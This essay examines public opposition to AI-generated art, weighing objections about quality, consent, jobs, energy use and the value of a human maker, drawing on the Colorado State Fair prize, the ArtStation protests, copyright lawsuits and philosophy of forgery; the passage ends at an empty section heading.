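# Public opposition to AI-generated art because of how it was made

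## What it means to object to how art was made

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing works and produces new text, images, sound or code on request. It became popular in 2022, when several companies released programs that make a detailed picture from a typed sentence. Many people have since refused to buy, publish, play or give prizes to work made with such programs. Some think the work is poor, while others object to how it was made and would reject it even if it were as good as a human artist's. People often make both complaints together, so telling them apart takes some care.

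### The Colorado prize

The dispute over AI-generated art became widely known after Jason M. Allen, who runs a tabletop game company, won first place for digital art by emerging artists at the Colorado State Fair in August 2022. He made his picture, "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", with Midjourney, a program that turns written descriptions into images. It shows draped women in a baroque hall gazing toward a bright portal. The prize was $300, and the category drew only 21 entries, according to Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition*.

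Allen had not hidden his use of Midjourney. Kevin Roose reported in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren’t Happy* (2022) that Allen entered as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney" and that the rules allowed any use of digital technology. The two judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program, but both later told a state spokeswoman that they would have given the picture the top prize anyway. One of them, Dagny McKinley, told Hyperallergic that the picture's layers of story had drawn her in and that it was worth looking at for a long time.

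A tweet denouncing the award got almost 90,000 likes. Commenters mourned the death of artistry, feared for creative jobs and denied that Allen could call himself an artist. One wrote that the problem was "not that they 'used AI'" but that the software had stolen from other artists' work. None of the angry commenters whom Roose and Hyperallergic quoted criticized the picture itself. The fair treated the entry as allowed under its rules. A year later, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year*, it began to require disclosure, meaning a maker's or seller's own statement of AI use. The game shop Steam now prints such statements on games' pages.

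### How an image generator works

Developers first collect pictures, usually with captions, from the open web. Roose put the number at millions for Midjourney and its rival DALL-E 2. In the method called diffusion, the training software adds random speckle, or "noise", to each picture and adjusts a very large set of numbers so that the model gets better at estimating which speckle to remove. After enough captioned pictures, those numbers reflect how things that people call "baroque" or "Victorian" tend to look. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's words.

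The program depends on the pictures it was trained on, even though it does not normally paste together stored copies of them. Most of the artists who made those pictures had no say. Vice's *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation* (2022) mentions artists who found mangled versions of their own signatures in images from Lensa, an app built on the generator Stable Diffusion. A mangled signature is good evidence that the training set contained signed artworks, but weaker evidence that the program copied any particular one. The dispute over training continues. In July 2026, a car photography company sued several AI firms over at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

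Allen's case is an unusually well-documented example of what the user does, because he applied for copyright in his picture and the US Copyright Office refused to register it unless he disclaimed the part that Midjourney had generated. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out his steps. He entered typed requests, called prompts, at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney produced a grid of four candidate images. He chose one, had the program make four variations on it, chose again, retouched the result in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. Hyperallergic reported that he spent more than 80 hours on prompts.

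In their brief, the office's lawyers argue that Allen supplied ideas, while random noise and Midjourney's training determined most of the visible image. They add that nothing shows his first 623 prompts influenced the 624th. Allen disputes their conclusion and was still asking a federal court to overturn the refusal in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The lawyers also concede that generators released since early 2025 let a user revise an image piece by piece in plain English. Users today can therefore control more of the picture than Allen could, and an objection based on the user's lack of control has to account for that.

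### Three reasons and a test

Suppose a reader turns down a novel because the figure on its AI-generated cover has six fingers. This is a quality objection, meaning an objection to flaws in the finished work.

A reader who has seen no flaw may still take the words "cover made with AI" on the shop's page as a warning sign, guessing that a publisher who saved money on the cover also saved money on the editing.

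A reader may admire a book's cover and still put the book back because the artists whose pictures trained the image generator never agreed to that use. This is a process objection, a reason to reject a work that concerns how it was made and would still apply if the finished work were identical to one made another way.

Most of the confusion arises when people treat the use of AI as a warning sign of poor quality. This sounds like an objection to the process, but it is a prediction about the work. Examining the book can refute that prediction, whereas nothing in the book can refute an objection to how it was made. The difference is easy to miss in everyday speech because some people use "slop", a dismissive word for AI-generated material, for bad work, while others use it for anything AI-generated.

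Changing only what people hear about a finished work's origin helps separate objections to how it was made from objections to how it looks. Nautilus' *We're Biased Against AI-Made Art* (2023) describes experiments in which Blaine Horton of Columbia Business School and colleagues did this with 28 images. They told people that a human or an AI had made each image, choosing the label at random, and asked them to rate qualities such as skill and monetary value. Here, an AI label is any statement to the audience that AI made all or part of a work, whether or not the statement is true. The label effect is the change in people's ratings of the same work when only the stated maker changes. Visible flaws, such as a six-fingered hand, cannot by themselves produce a label effect because they are present under either label.

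The Colorado judges took the test by accident. They chose a picture, learned something new about its origin, and stood by their choice. This is weak evidence, since there were only two judges and they were defending an award they had already made, but it shows how a person without a label effect would respond.

However, a label effect does not prove that people have a process objection. People told that a program made a picture may infer flaws they cannot see, or look for faults they would otherwise have overlooked. This explanation is more plausible for a forty-hour game, which nobody can inspect before paying, than for a picture they can take in at a glance. The label can also change what some questions mean. "How much skill went into this?" is partly a question about the maker, so people may infer a lower answer for an AI picture without being hostile to AI.

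The test can also miss an objection. Someone might give a picture nine out of ten under both labels and still refuse to hang the AI version. A researcher who collected only ratings would conclude that this person did not care how the picture was made. The result can therefore depend on whether a study measures what people think of a work or what they are willing to do with it. Even when a label effect does come from an objection to the process, it does not show which objection. Someone who objects that artists were not paid for the work used in training and someone who wants pictures to be made by a human may lower their ratings by the same amount.

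### Products and processes

Shoppers often reject a product because of how it was made, even when nothing is wrong with the product itself. Many pay extra for cage-free eggs, though these may look and taste the same as other eggs, and many avoid shirts made in sweatshops, even if the shirts fit as well as any others.

*Preferences for Processes*, by the legal scholar Douglas Kysar (2004), distinguishes information about a product, such as whether it could harm its user, from information about the process behind it, such as whether making it harmed workers, animals or the environment. Regulators and trade lawyers had tended to treat only product information as a proper concern of consumers, at least where the process left no physical trace in the goods. Kysar thought the distinction was far too weak to justify this, because consumers plainly have preferences about both.

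Kysar's evidence comes from surveys and sales. In one American survey he cites, 76 percent said they would pay $5 more for a shirt from a safe and healthy workplace than for one from a harsh and unsafe one. Sales are stronger evidence, because survey respondents don't have to spend any money, and buyers around the world spent $260 million on goods with a Fairtrade label in 2002. Organic food sold far more, but Kysar warned that its buyers want fewer pesticide residues as well as a better kind of farming, and that the two motives are hard to separate. The fixed-work test has the same problem whenever an AI label makes people suspect the work itself.

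Kysar then gave three accounts of why anyone would hold such a preference. On the instrumental account, buyers want to change the practice. They avoid sweatshop shirts, for example, so that factories will improve. This cannot fully explain the preference, because one shopper's choice changes almost nothing, and a purely calculating shopper would leave the boycott to others. On the expressive account, buyers value the chance to cast a sort of vote, whether or not it affects the outcome. On the ethical account, they want to avoid taking part in wrongdoing themselves. A person may refuse chocolate that enslaved children helped to produce, for example, while expecting the trade to continue.

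All three kinds of reason also apply to AI art. An illustrator who organises a boycott to protect commissions has an instrumental reason, and ought to be open to evidence that the boycott is failing or that the commissions are safe. Someone who would feel complicit in using a generator, even in private, has an ethical reason, which such evidence hardly affects.

None of this shows that a preference about process deserves respect merely because people hold it. The critics Kysar answers pointed out that consumers can be badly informed about how things are made, usually citing genetically modified food, and that interest groups can exploit their fears. Some process preferences are prejudice, as when customers shun a firm because of who works there. Kysar accepted that danger and wanted the law to guard against it. His argument places objections to AI art among other familiar preferences about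 process, but it does not settle whether they are more like refusing to buy sweatshop clothes or disliking an unfamiliar kind of maker.

### The ArtStation protests

The artists who protested against AI-generated images on ArtStation in December 2022 had several kinds of reasons. Illustrators and game artists use the site, which is owned by the games company Epic Games, to show their portfolios to employers. That month, AI-generated images began to appear among the featured work on its main pages. Benj Edwards's *Artists stage mass protest against AI-generated artwork on ArtStation* traces the protest's beginnings to 5 December, when the Bulgarian artist Alexander Nanitchkov tweeted that such images rested on work "soullessly stolen" from artists and photographers. Nanitchkov also designed the protest's emblem, a red "no" sign across the letters "AI". On 13 December the illustrator Nicholas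 Kole posted it to his portfolio and invited others to do the same. By the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022), thousands had done so and the emblem had flooded the site's trending page.

ArtStation replied that its guidelines did not forbid AI tools and that it did not want to become a "gatekeeper" that stifled AI research and commercialisation. It promised tags that would let artists opt their work out of training, but would not apply them by default. PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* reports that the statement drew furious replies and led some users to delete their accounts.

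The bluntest complaint about consent comes from a post by happyrock, in *Special New Artwork You Don’t Want To Miss*: "AI scraping is theft, no content without consent." Kole, speaking to Vice, also called the images the output of a machine that used data mined from human labour. But he added that art is intrinsically human and that an artist makes every mark with an intention. This is a different objection to the process, and it would still apply if every artist in the training set had signed a contract. He then predicted a world full of "meaningless, regurgitative cardboard cutouts", which is at least partly a complaint about quality.

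Another objection was to the number of AI images. In 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images*, the digital sculptor George Crudo objected that they drew attention away from human artists on a site where people come to hire them. Better AI images would make this problem worse, so this cannot be an objection to their quality. It concerns what cheap production does to a market more than how any single picture was made. Each of these reasons was enough to make Kole and his fellow protesters want the images gone, so they had no need to rank them, but anyone who wants to know what would satisfy the protesters has to.

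### Three views of the objection

One objection is that AI art is made unjustly, because developers took artists' work without permission or payment and now sell a product that competes with those artists for jobs. If people object for this reason, many of them should drop the objection once a developer licenses its training pictures and illustrators keep their livelihoods.

Others think part of an artwork's value comes from a person having made it. They would expect licensing to change little, and people to value a picture less once they learn that a program made it, no matter how good it looks or how fairly the developer treated everyone involved.

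The remaining view is that the objection is about quality or is a passing bias. On this view, people dislike AI art because much of it is bad, because they assume it is, or because it is new; Roose recalls that many painters recoiled from the camera. People who hold this view would expect the hostility to fade as the work improves and the tools become ordinary.

These views differ on factual questions that research and market data can at least partly answer. One is whether an AI label lowers the value of an otherwise unchanged work, and by how much. Another is whether people still prefer human work when they aren't told who made it. The others are whether opponents soften when asked to imagine that AI art does no harm, and whether players turn against a game they would otherwise enjoy because AI was used to make it, even if that use left no trace in the game.

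## The view that AI art is made unjustly: consent, pay and jobs

People who call AI art unjust usually object first that it is theft. In November 2026 the animation director Samuel Deats called generative AI "a massive art heist" and wished shame on the developers who use it and the platforms that allow it (McFerran, *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*, 2026). People who share this view also worry about jobs, electricity and what their purchases encourage. These complaints need to be considered separately because a remedy for one can leave another unresolved.

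### Consent

Simon Willison and Andy Baio found many pictures from DeviantArt, a site where artists post their work, in the training data for Stable Diffusion, according to *A Pathway Towards Responsible AI Generated Content* (2023). *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022) backed artists who complained that developers had "effectively stolen" their work by training commercial products on it. In full, the argument runs:

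1. To train image generators, developers copied artists' pictures.
2. They neither asked the artists nor paid them.
3. They sell access to the result.
4. It is wrong to build a commercial product out of people's work without their permission or payment.
5. So the developers wronged the artists.

For the early generators, few people dispute the facts in lines 1 to 3, so the argument depends on line 4. But its conclusion is only about developers, so someone who refuses to buy a game with AI pictures needs a further step to justify that refusal, such as Kysar's ethical reason, the wish to take no part in wrongdoing.

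Artists have lost a say in how others use their pictures, and perhaps a fee. "Theft" is a loose word for this, since they still have the pictures. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) sums up their demands as compensation, control and credit. Many artists also say that AI companies have turned their style and creative identity into a commodity, according to *The Ethical Implications of AI in Creative Industries* (2025). Copyright generally protects particular pictures, not styles, so this complaint is stronger morally than legally.

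Defenders of AI art usually reply that training is a kind of learning. Painters study other painters' work without asking, and nobody thinks they owe a fee for it. In 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge who heard a suit by authors against the AI company Anthropic, likened its language model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. Technology companies make a related argument based on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without a licence. They say their systems transform the works into something new, as Claims Journal explains in *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

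Opponents often answer that no student could look at millions of pictures or produce thousands a day. That is true, but it mostly concerns the market, and it would apply equally to a program whose developers had asked everyone's permission. A better answer is that a painter who posted her work online in 2015 knew and accepted that other painters would study it, but could hardly have accepted its use in an image generator, because almost nobody foresaw one. The comparison with students does not settle whether publishing a picture means accepting unforeseen uses.

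Some companies have tried to obtain consent by letting artists opt out. *A Shift In Artistic Practices through Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likens the taking of online art to colonial enclosure, yet treats Stability AI's opt-out as a way for artists to express consent. This seems too generous, because an opt-out counts silence as permission, and many artists will never have heard of the dataset that contains their work.

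The argument would not apply to a generator trained only on pictures whose makers agreed to that use and were paid for it. Adobe moved in this direction in 2023 with Firefly, which it said it had trained on its own stock library, openly licensed work and pictures out of copyright. Some contributors to the library objected that they had accepted its terms before such generators existed. Adobe also acknowledged in 2024 that about 5 percent of the training pictures had come from other AI programs. A company can therefore have a licence for every picture it uses and still rely on work that other developers used without permission.

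Some artists seem to care about consent and pay. In *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025), beginners' willingness to use built-in AI tools depended on permission and pay, and they wanted to see where the data came from. But they were considering a tool for their own use, so their views are a poor guide to those of professionals whose clients might use such a tool instead of hiring them.

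Payment could also come later. *A Pathway Towards Responsible AI Generated Content* suggests paying consenting artists each time someone uses the tool, in proportion to what their work contributed. Each artist's share would be hard to calculate because training blends the influence of so many pictures. A flat sum is simpler, and authors have already obtained a very large one through a lawsuit.

### Where the lawsuits stand

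American courts have not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without a licence, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that training on books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate sites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and rejected arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Meta won a similar case in June 2025, but Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that a fair-use defence could fail if authors proved that a flood of AI works was competing with theirs. Both fair-use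 rulings were limited to the facts of their cases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to decide a case on AI training. It rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court rulings. The judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

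Visual artists still have no trial date in their class action against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, which dates from January 2023. The main hearing is on 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Disney and other film studios are still gathering evidence against Midjourney, which must copy its training data into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images lost its copyright claim against Stability AI in the High Court in 2025 and has appealed, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on AI training. Its adviser Maciej Szpunar, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), called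 the questions about training inadmissible in the case before the court. He added that training does involve copying, but saw no unreasonable harm to rights-holders in applying the EU's exception for text and data mining. In the United States, rights-holders filed eight more AI copyright suits in November 2026 alone, according to Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026).

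Deats also called generative AI "blatantly illegal", which goes further than the courts have. The consent argument does not depend on that claim, since many lawful business practices are unfair. A developer could win on fair use and still have given artists grounds for complaint.

A settlement does not amount to consent either. Anthropic paid authors for pirating their books but gave them no veto over training. Payments for pictures might also be tiny. Stability AI and its partners trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on roughly two billion captioned pictures. If $1.5 billion were split equally among them, the payment would be about 75 cents per picture. An illustrator with 400 pictures in the set would receive $300, which may be less than she charges for one commission.

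### Competition for work

That illustrator probably has more to fear from losing commissions. Her argument would go like this:

1. Generators supply pictures very cheaply to people who would otherwise hire illustrators.
2. Some of those people stop hiring them.
3. The generators can do this only because developers trained them on illustrators' work.
4. It is unfair to use people's work to take away their living.
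5. So it is unfair to replace illustrators with these generators.

Line 3 distinguishes this argument from a general complaint about machines. Photography took work from portrait painters, but cameras were built without using their portraits. An opponent of AI art who drops line 3 has to explain why illustrators deserve a protection that weavers and typesetters did not get.

Licensing does little to protect illustrators' jobs. Suppose a developer pays ten thousand willing illustrators for their pictures. The resulting generator will take work from illustrators who refused just as it will from those who signed. Each may sign because she expects the developer to find enough pictures without hers, so refusing would cost her the fee and save nobody's job. Illustrators as a group may then be worse off, even though everyone whose pictures were used agreed and was paid.

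The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights-holders, makes a narrower argument in a brief supporting the copyright owners who are suing OpenAI in New York. It argues that a robust market in licences for AI training already exists and that courts should count harm to that market. This argument covers the licence fees that developers should have paid, but not the work an illustrator loses when a client switches to a fully licensed generator.

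Evidence that commissions have held up would answer the competition argument, and so would an agreement that protects the people at risk. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, sought such an agreement when it went on strike against major game companies in 2024 and 2025. It mainly demanded rules on consent and pay when studios make AI copies of performers' voices and movements. The union did not ask studios to give up AI altogether, which suggests that it was fighting over the terms on which they could use it.

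The argument is weakest where nobody would have hired an artist. GamesRadar+'s *Devs don't buy Steam disclosure claiming gen AI was a necessity* describes the reaction to Bahast, a fantasy role-playing game. Its solo developer wrote on Steam that releasing the game in a reasonable time without AI had been "nearly impossible", and offered to use less AI if players' support made the game financially stable. Other small developers were scornful. David Lindsey Pittman of Minor Key Games replied that tiny teams had made games without the "art-stealing-cheat-machine". Another wrote that they were unemployed and still made every asset by hand.

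These replies are good evidence that AI was not strictly necessary, but they do not show that an artist lost a job because of Bahast. If its developer had drawn the monsters by hand, no illustrator would have earned anything from them either. Other small developers and people who sell ready-made game art are more likely to have lost out. Pittman's word "cheat" fits the case of the small developers, because those who spend months on their own art compete for the same buyers as someone who skipped that work. The charge of "stealing" repeats the consent argument, which a small budget does not answer.

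The available figures do not show how typical Bahast is. McFerran cites a count of more than 63,000 Steam releases in which the share disclosing generative AI rose from 1.7 percent in January 2024 to 26.4 percent in October 2025 and 49.9 percent in October 2026. He says the true share is probably higher because some developers keep quiet to avoid a backlash. But the count does not distinguish studios that dismissed their illustrators from hobbyists who never had any.

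### What a purchase encourages

A player might accept that Bahast cost no artist a job and still refuse to buy it. Buying the game rewards its developer for using AI and shows others that players will put up with it. If enough players buy it, studios that can afford artists will use AI too, and AI art will become too common to resist. On this argument, buyers should refuse even the uses that do little harm by themselves.

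Developers may be noticing the opposition. GamesRadar+ reports that a lead at Pocketpair, which makes Palworld, says the studio avoids AI because players hate it. But disclosures of AI use on Steam kept rising through years of protest. That rise fits the fear that AI is becoming normal, but it also weakens the argument for boycotting on the grounds that boycotts work.

Defenders of boycotts can use a calculation that philosophers also apply to buying meat to answer the common objection that one small purchase makes no measurable difference. Suppose a publisher will return to human illustrators once it has lost 1,000 sales, and nobody knows how close it is to that number. Each refusal to buy then has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that changes the publisher's decision. If the change would bring illustrators $50,000 of work, each refusal brings them $50 of work on average, even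 though almost every refusal has no effect.

The calculation is sound if lost sales lead publishers to change their practices. But publishers may blame the price or the weather instead, or be so far from the threshold that a well-informed player can be sure of making no difference. The calculation also doesn't cover private use, such as making a birthday card at home with a free generator, which sends no signal to any game publisher.

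The argument that using AI art helps make it normal depends on the arguments about consent and jobs, because normalizing a practice is bad only if the practice itself is bad. If developers had paid willing artists, and illustrators had kept their livelihoods, there would be little reason to worry about AI pictures becoming ordinary. But the argument adds a reason to reject small uses as well as large ones.

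### Electricity and water

Critics who object on environmental grounds argue that data centres use electricity, and often water for cooling, in ways that harm people who gain nothing from the pictures. They consider it wasteful to generate the pictures because an artist could have made them without that harm.

Allen's 624 prompts produced about 2,500 candidate images. If each used ten watt-hours, a figure assumed for illustration, the total would be 25 kilowatt-hours. A gaming computer that draws 300 watts uses 12 kilowatt-hours over a forty-hour game, so Allen's picture would have taken about as much electricity as two players finishing one game. This comparison leaves out the illustrator's computer, which may also run for days, and the electricity used to train the generator, which a fair estimate would spread over all its users. Even if the assumed figure were far too low, the pictures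 in a game with thousands of players would account for a small part of the game's electricity use.

The argument is stronger against the growth of the AI industry as a whole, but pictures are only one of AI's many uses. Someone who avoids AI art for this reason should worry at least as much about games whose programmers rely on AI to write code, and Steam's disclosures have not covered coding tools since January 2026. Cleaner power would also remove much of the objection without changing how the pictures are made.

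Suppose Bahast's developer had used a fully licensed generator running on clean power, and would otherwise have drawn the monsters alone. No artist whose work was in the training set would have been wronged, and no illustrator would have lost a commission. A player could still worry that larger studios would follow the example. Surveys would be needed to find out whether most opponents would drop their objections, but some clearly would not, because they want a person to have drawn the monsters.

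## The view that a human maker is part of what art is worth

A player may want a game's monsters to have been drawn by a person, yet be unable to point to anything on the screen that would look different. People who share this wish think a work's history is part of its value, so two objects can look identical and still differ in worth. This is plainly true of keepsakes. A widow would not swap her wedding ring for an identical one from the same shop. The claim about art is stronger because it concerns how good a work is as art, not only what it means to its owner. Philosophers debated this claim long before image generators existed, mostly by asking what is wrong with a perfect fake.

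### The puzzle of the perfect fake

In 1937 a Rotterdam museum unveiled *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* as a work by Vermeer, and a leading authority on Dutch painting called it "every inch a Vermeer". It was a forgery by Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whom critics had dismissed. He later painted more than a dozen other false old masters, as Denis Dutton recounts in *Artistic Crimes* (1979). One of his fakes ended up in Hermann Göring's collection, and van Meegeren confessed only after the war, when he was on trial for selling a national treasure to the enemy.

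Museums take such pictures down, which is puzzling if one accepts the following argument:

1. How good a picture is as art depends only on how it looks.
2. Learning that a picture is a fake does not change how it looks.
3. So learning that it is a fake cannot change how good it is as art.

The writer Arthur Koestler thought that anyone who paid a fortune for an original but had no interest in a copy they could not tell from it was confused or a snob. People often defend AI art with the same argument, putting an AI-generated work in place of the copy.

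To see how the replies apply to AI, suppose a painter spends a month on a view of a harbour at dusk. Someone else types one line into a generator and prints the result on canvas. By chance, the two pictures look exactly alike. Unlike van Meegeren, the second person tells everyone where the picture came from, so an argument that depends on deceit does not apply.

In *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965), Alfred Lessing accepted that a fake could be as beautiful as an original but argued that it lacked originality. *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* (Irvin, 2007) explains that he meant the novelty and achievement of an artist's or school's whole body of work, judged against its own time. Van Meegeren's twentieth-century imitation of Vermeer added nothing new to art because Vermeer had already introduced that style in the seventeenth century.

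Lessing's account gives opponents of AI art less support than they might hope, because it separates new work from derivative work, whoever made it. The generated harbour is unoriginal if it repeats a manner that painters worked out decades ago, but so is the human painter's harbour if she works in the same manner. Many illustrators who draw dragons for games also work in a style they inherited. Programs, meanwhile, can sometimes produce novel work. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called AICAN, whose designers wanted it to depart from existing styles as well as learn from them.

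### Goodman on learning to see a difference

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman considered a viewer who knows that one of two pictures is a fake but cannot yet see any difference between them. He thought this knowledge made an aesthetic difference for her, and *Goodman and Cavell on fakes* (Allesøe, 2018) sets out his three reasons. The knowledge is evidence that there may be a difference she could learn to see, it makes her present looking a kind of training for seeing it, and it changes how she ought to look at the two pictures now.

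Van Meegeren's career supports Goodman's point about training. Once experts had accepted his first fake, they used it as an example of what a Vermeer looked like, which made each later fake seem more plausible. After he confessed, they removed the fakes from the list of Vermeers and grouped them as van Meegerens. Laypeople can now easily tell the two painters apart, though the best experts of the 1930s could not.

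Suppose a viewer learns which of two harbour pictures came from the generator. She looks harder at the ropes and the water, and with practice she may notice a reflection that does not match its boat, or she may find nothing. If both pictures were digital files that matched pixel for pixel, she could not find any difference. Any difference she did find might also favour the generator, and Irvin notes that Goodman expressly denied arguing that fakes are worse. The encyclopedia entry *Art, Authenticity in* objects that he confused an aesthetic difference with one that is merely relevant to aesthetics. The chance of finding a flaw is not itself a flaw. For Goodman's viewer, then, an AI label is a reason to inspect the picture, which puts his argument closer to a quality objection than to a process objection.

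Irvin also points out that while van Meegeren's fakes passed as Vermeers, they gave people false ideas about Vermeer, which could also distort how people judged other painters. Unlabelled AI pictures could do similar damage. Someone who learned about watercolour from a website full of generated watercolours would pick up false ideas about what a brush can do on wet paper. This is a good argument for disclosure, but not for rejecting pictures that are honestly labelled.

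### Dutton on achievement

Dutton rejected the first line of the argument, that only looks matter. He imagined a listener who is dazzled by a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes* until a friend tells him that the pianist played at practice speed and engineers sped up the recording. The sound has not changed, yet the listener's enthusiasm fades, and Dutton thought this reasonable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

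1. A work of art is the result of something a person did.
2. To understand it as art, one has to know what that person achieved.
3. What they achieved depends on the means they used and the limits they worked within.
4. Works that look or sound the same can come from different achievements.
5. So they can differ as works of art.

Painters in fifteenth-century Italy, for example, had to give the Virgin Mary a red robe and a blue cloak, colours that are hard to harmonise. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, while Filippino Lippi used it to hide the robe completely. A viewer who sees only a pleasant arrangement of colours has missed how they solved the problem. Dutton also borrowed an example from the philosopher John Dewey, in which people admire an object as a primitive carving and then learn that it formed naturally. They can still call it angular or even graceful, but no longer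 witty.

The harbour pictures might show a single lit window in a row of dark houses. A viewer may call the painted version restrained, because the painter could have lit ten windows and chose to light one. The generated version also shows one light, but nobody chose to leave the other windows dark. Windows were not in the prompt, and the lit one came from random noise and the program's training.

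This is fully a process objection, but it is narrower than many opponents of AI art would like. Dutton objected to fakes because they misrepresent an achievement, which an openly labelled picture does not do. He expected new tools to change what counts as an achievement. He wrote that if sped-up recordings became normal, listeners would praise the engineers, and he would not oppose this. He also thought it philistine to treat an admired picture as worthless once it proves to be a fake. On this view, he could object to someone praising the generated harbour picture for its brushwork, but not to someone hanging it on a wall.

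The philosopher Kendall Walton comes closer to the popular complaint in a remark that Dutton quotes in his notes. Walton said that a believer may see the hand of God in the Grand Canyon, but that making it was hardly an achievement for an all-powerful being because it was "too easy to be impressive". Many people seem to feel the same about a picture that an AI made in ten seconds.

Irvin doubts that difficulty matters so much. She imagines a painter with failing eyesight who works through a small magnifying glass and has to remember the rest of the canvas. Two parts of the finished picture clash in style. Viewers who know about the painter's eyesight may admire her more and blame her less, but the clash is still a flaw. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a harder job makes a better picture. It is a weaker reply to the point about the lit window, which concerns whether anyone made a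 choice, however easy.

### The effort heuristic

Psychologists have tested whether people value art by the work that went into it. Justin Kruger and colleagues proposed in *The Effort Heuristic* (2004) that people use effort as a rough guide to quality when quality is hard to judge. In their first experiment, people read the same poem after being told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those told 18 hours liked the poem better and thought a magazine would pay more for it.

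The second experiment used two abstract paintings by Deborah Kleven. Half the participants heard that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the others heard the reverse. Each group tended to prefer the painting it believed had taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on effort as much as everyone else. In the third experiment, people rated medieval armour more highly if they thought the blacksmith had spent 110 hours on it rather than 15. The stated hours made more difference when the photograph of the armour was blurred.

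Later results are mixed. Ziano and colleagues repeated the first two experiments in 2023, according to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. They confirmed the result for the paintings but not for the poem, and a revised version of the poem experiment was inconclusive. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that whether people take effort as a sign of quality depends on what they already believe about art. They led some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. Only the first group took more effort as a sign of better work.

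The hours of work counted for more when the photograph was blurred, which should not have happened if people valued effort only for its own sake. They seem to have used the hours partly as a clue to quality that they could not see for themselves. To that extent, the effort heuristic supports the view that hostility to AI art rests on a guess about quality. But all the makers in these experiments were human, so the results are evidence that people reward longer human work, not that they penalise a machine.

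### Originals and copies

In five experiments reported in *Art and Authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Paul Bloom studied how people value original objects and duplicates. People marked down a duplicate painting far more than a duplicate car. In one of the experiments, people read about two artists who had painted nearly identical landscapes. They valued the second painting more if the likeness was a coincidence than if its painter had copied the first. People also valued an artwork more if the artist had handled it a great deal, but such contact mattered less for ordinary useful objects.

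George Newman and Paul Bloom concluded in a 2012 paper that people value original artworks for two reasons. People see an original as a unique creative act, much as Denis Dutton thought, and they value the artist's physical contact with it. Newman and Bloom called the second reason contagion, because people treat the object as if something of the artist had rubbed off on it.

Contagion cannot explain much of the hostility to AI art in games, because nobody has touched a digital picture, whether a person or a program made it. The landscapes that matched by coincidence are a closer parallel to the two harbours. Participants were fairly generous to the second painter, who had done her own creative work without copying. Whether they would be as generous to an image generator depends on whether they think any creative work took place, which Newman and Bloom did not ask. The participants were also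 judging imaginary objects, and some may have been guessing what collectors would pay.

### Intention

A work can have effort, intention or communication without the others, though the three are easy to confuse. An apprentice who spends a month copying his master's painting puts in great effort but decides very little. A photographer who presses the shutter at the right moment intends the picture but makes little effort. Someone who keeps a diary in a private code means every word but communicates nothing to anyone else.

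Painters often keep an accidental drip because they like it, so Nicholas Kole goes too far in claiming that an artist makes every mark with an intention. But keeping the drip is a decision, and when a generator produces one, somebody has to notice it before deciding to keep it. Bianchi and colleagues describe a human artwork as the result of a personal and cultural journey, and say that AI imitates only the form of the finished product. They add that human creativity also works on what people have already learned. Reliance on earlier art is therefore a poor reason to deny that a program can be creative.

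The classic objection to judging art by intention comes from *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), in which the critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard of literary success. If a poet carried out the plan, the poem itself shows what it was, and if not, explaining the plan in a letter or interview won't improve the poem. A defender of AI art can add that a poem can succeed even if nobody meant anything by it.

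People who think the maker matters can accept most of this. Wimsatt and Beardsley rejected the author's plans as a standard for judging a poem, but they agreed that poems do not come about by accident. A viewer who calls the painted harbour restrained assumes that someone chose to light a single window, but she doesn't need to know anything else about the painter's plans. A stricter critic could reply that restraint is a way a picture can look, just as music can sound sad when nobody is sad, and that both harbours have it. That seems right for some words but wrong for others, such as "witty". Few people would call a parrot witty, even if it repeated an apt remark that made them laugh.

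### Communication

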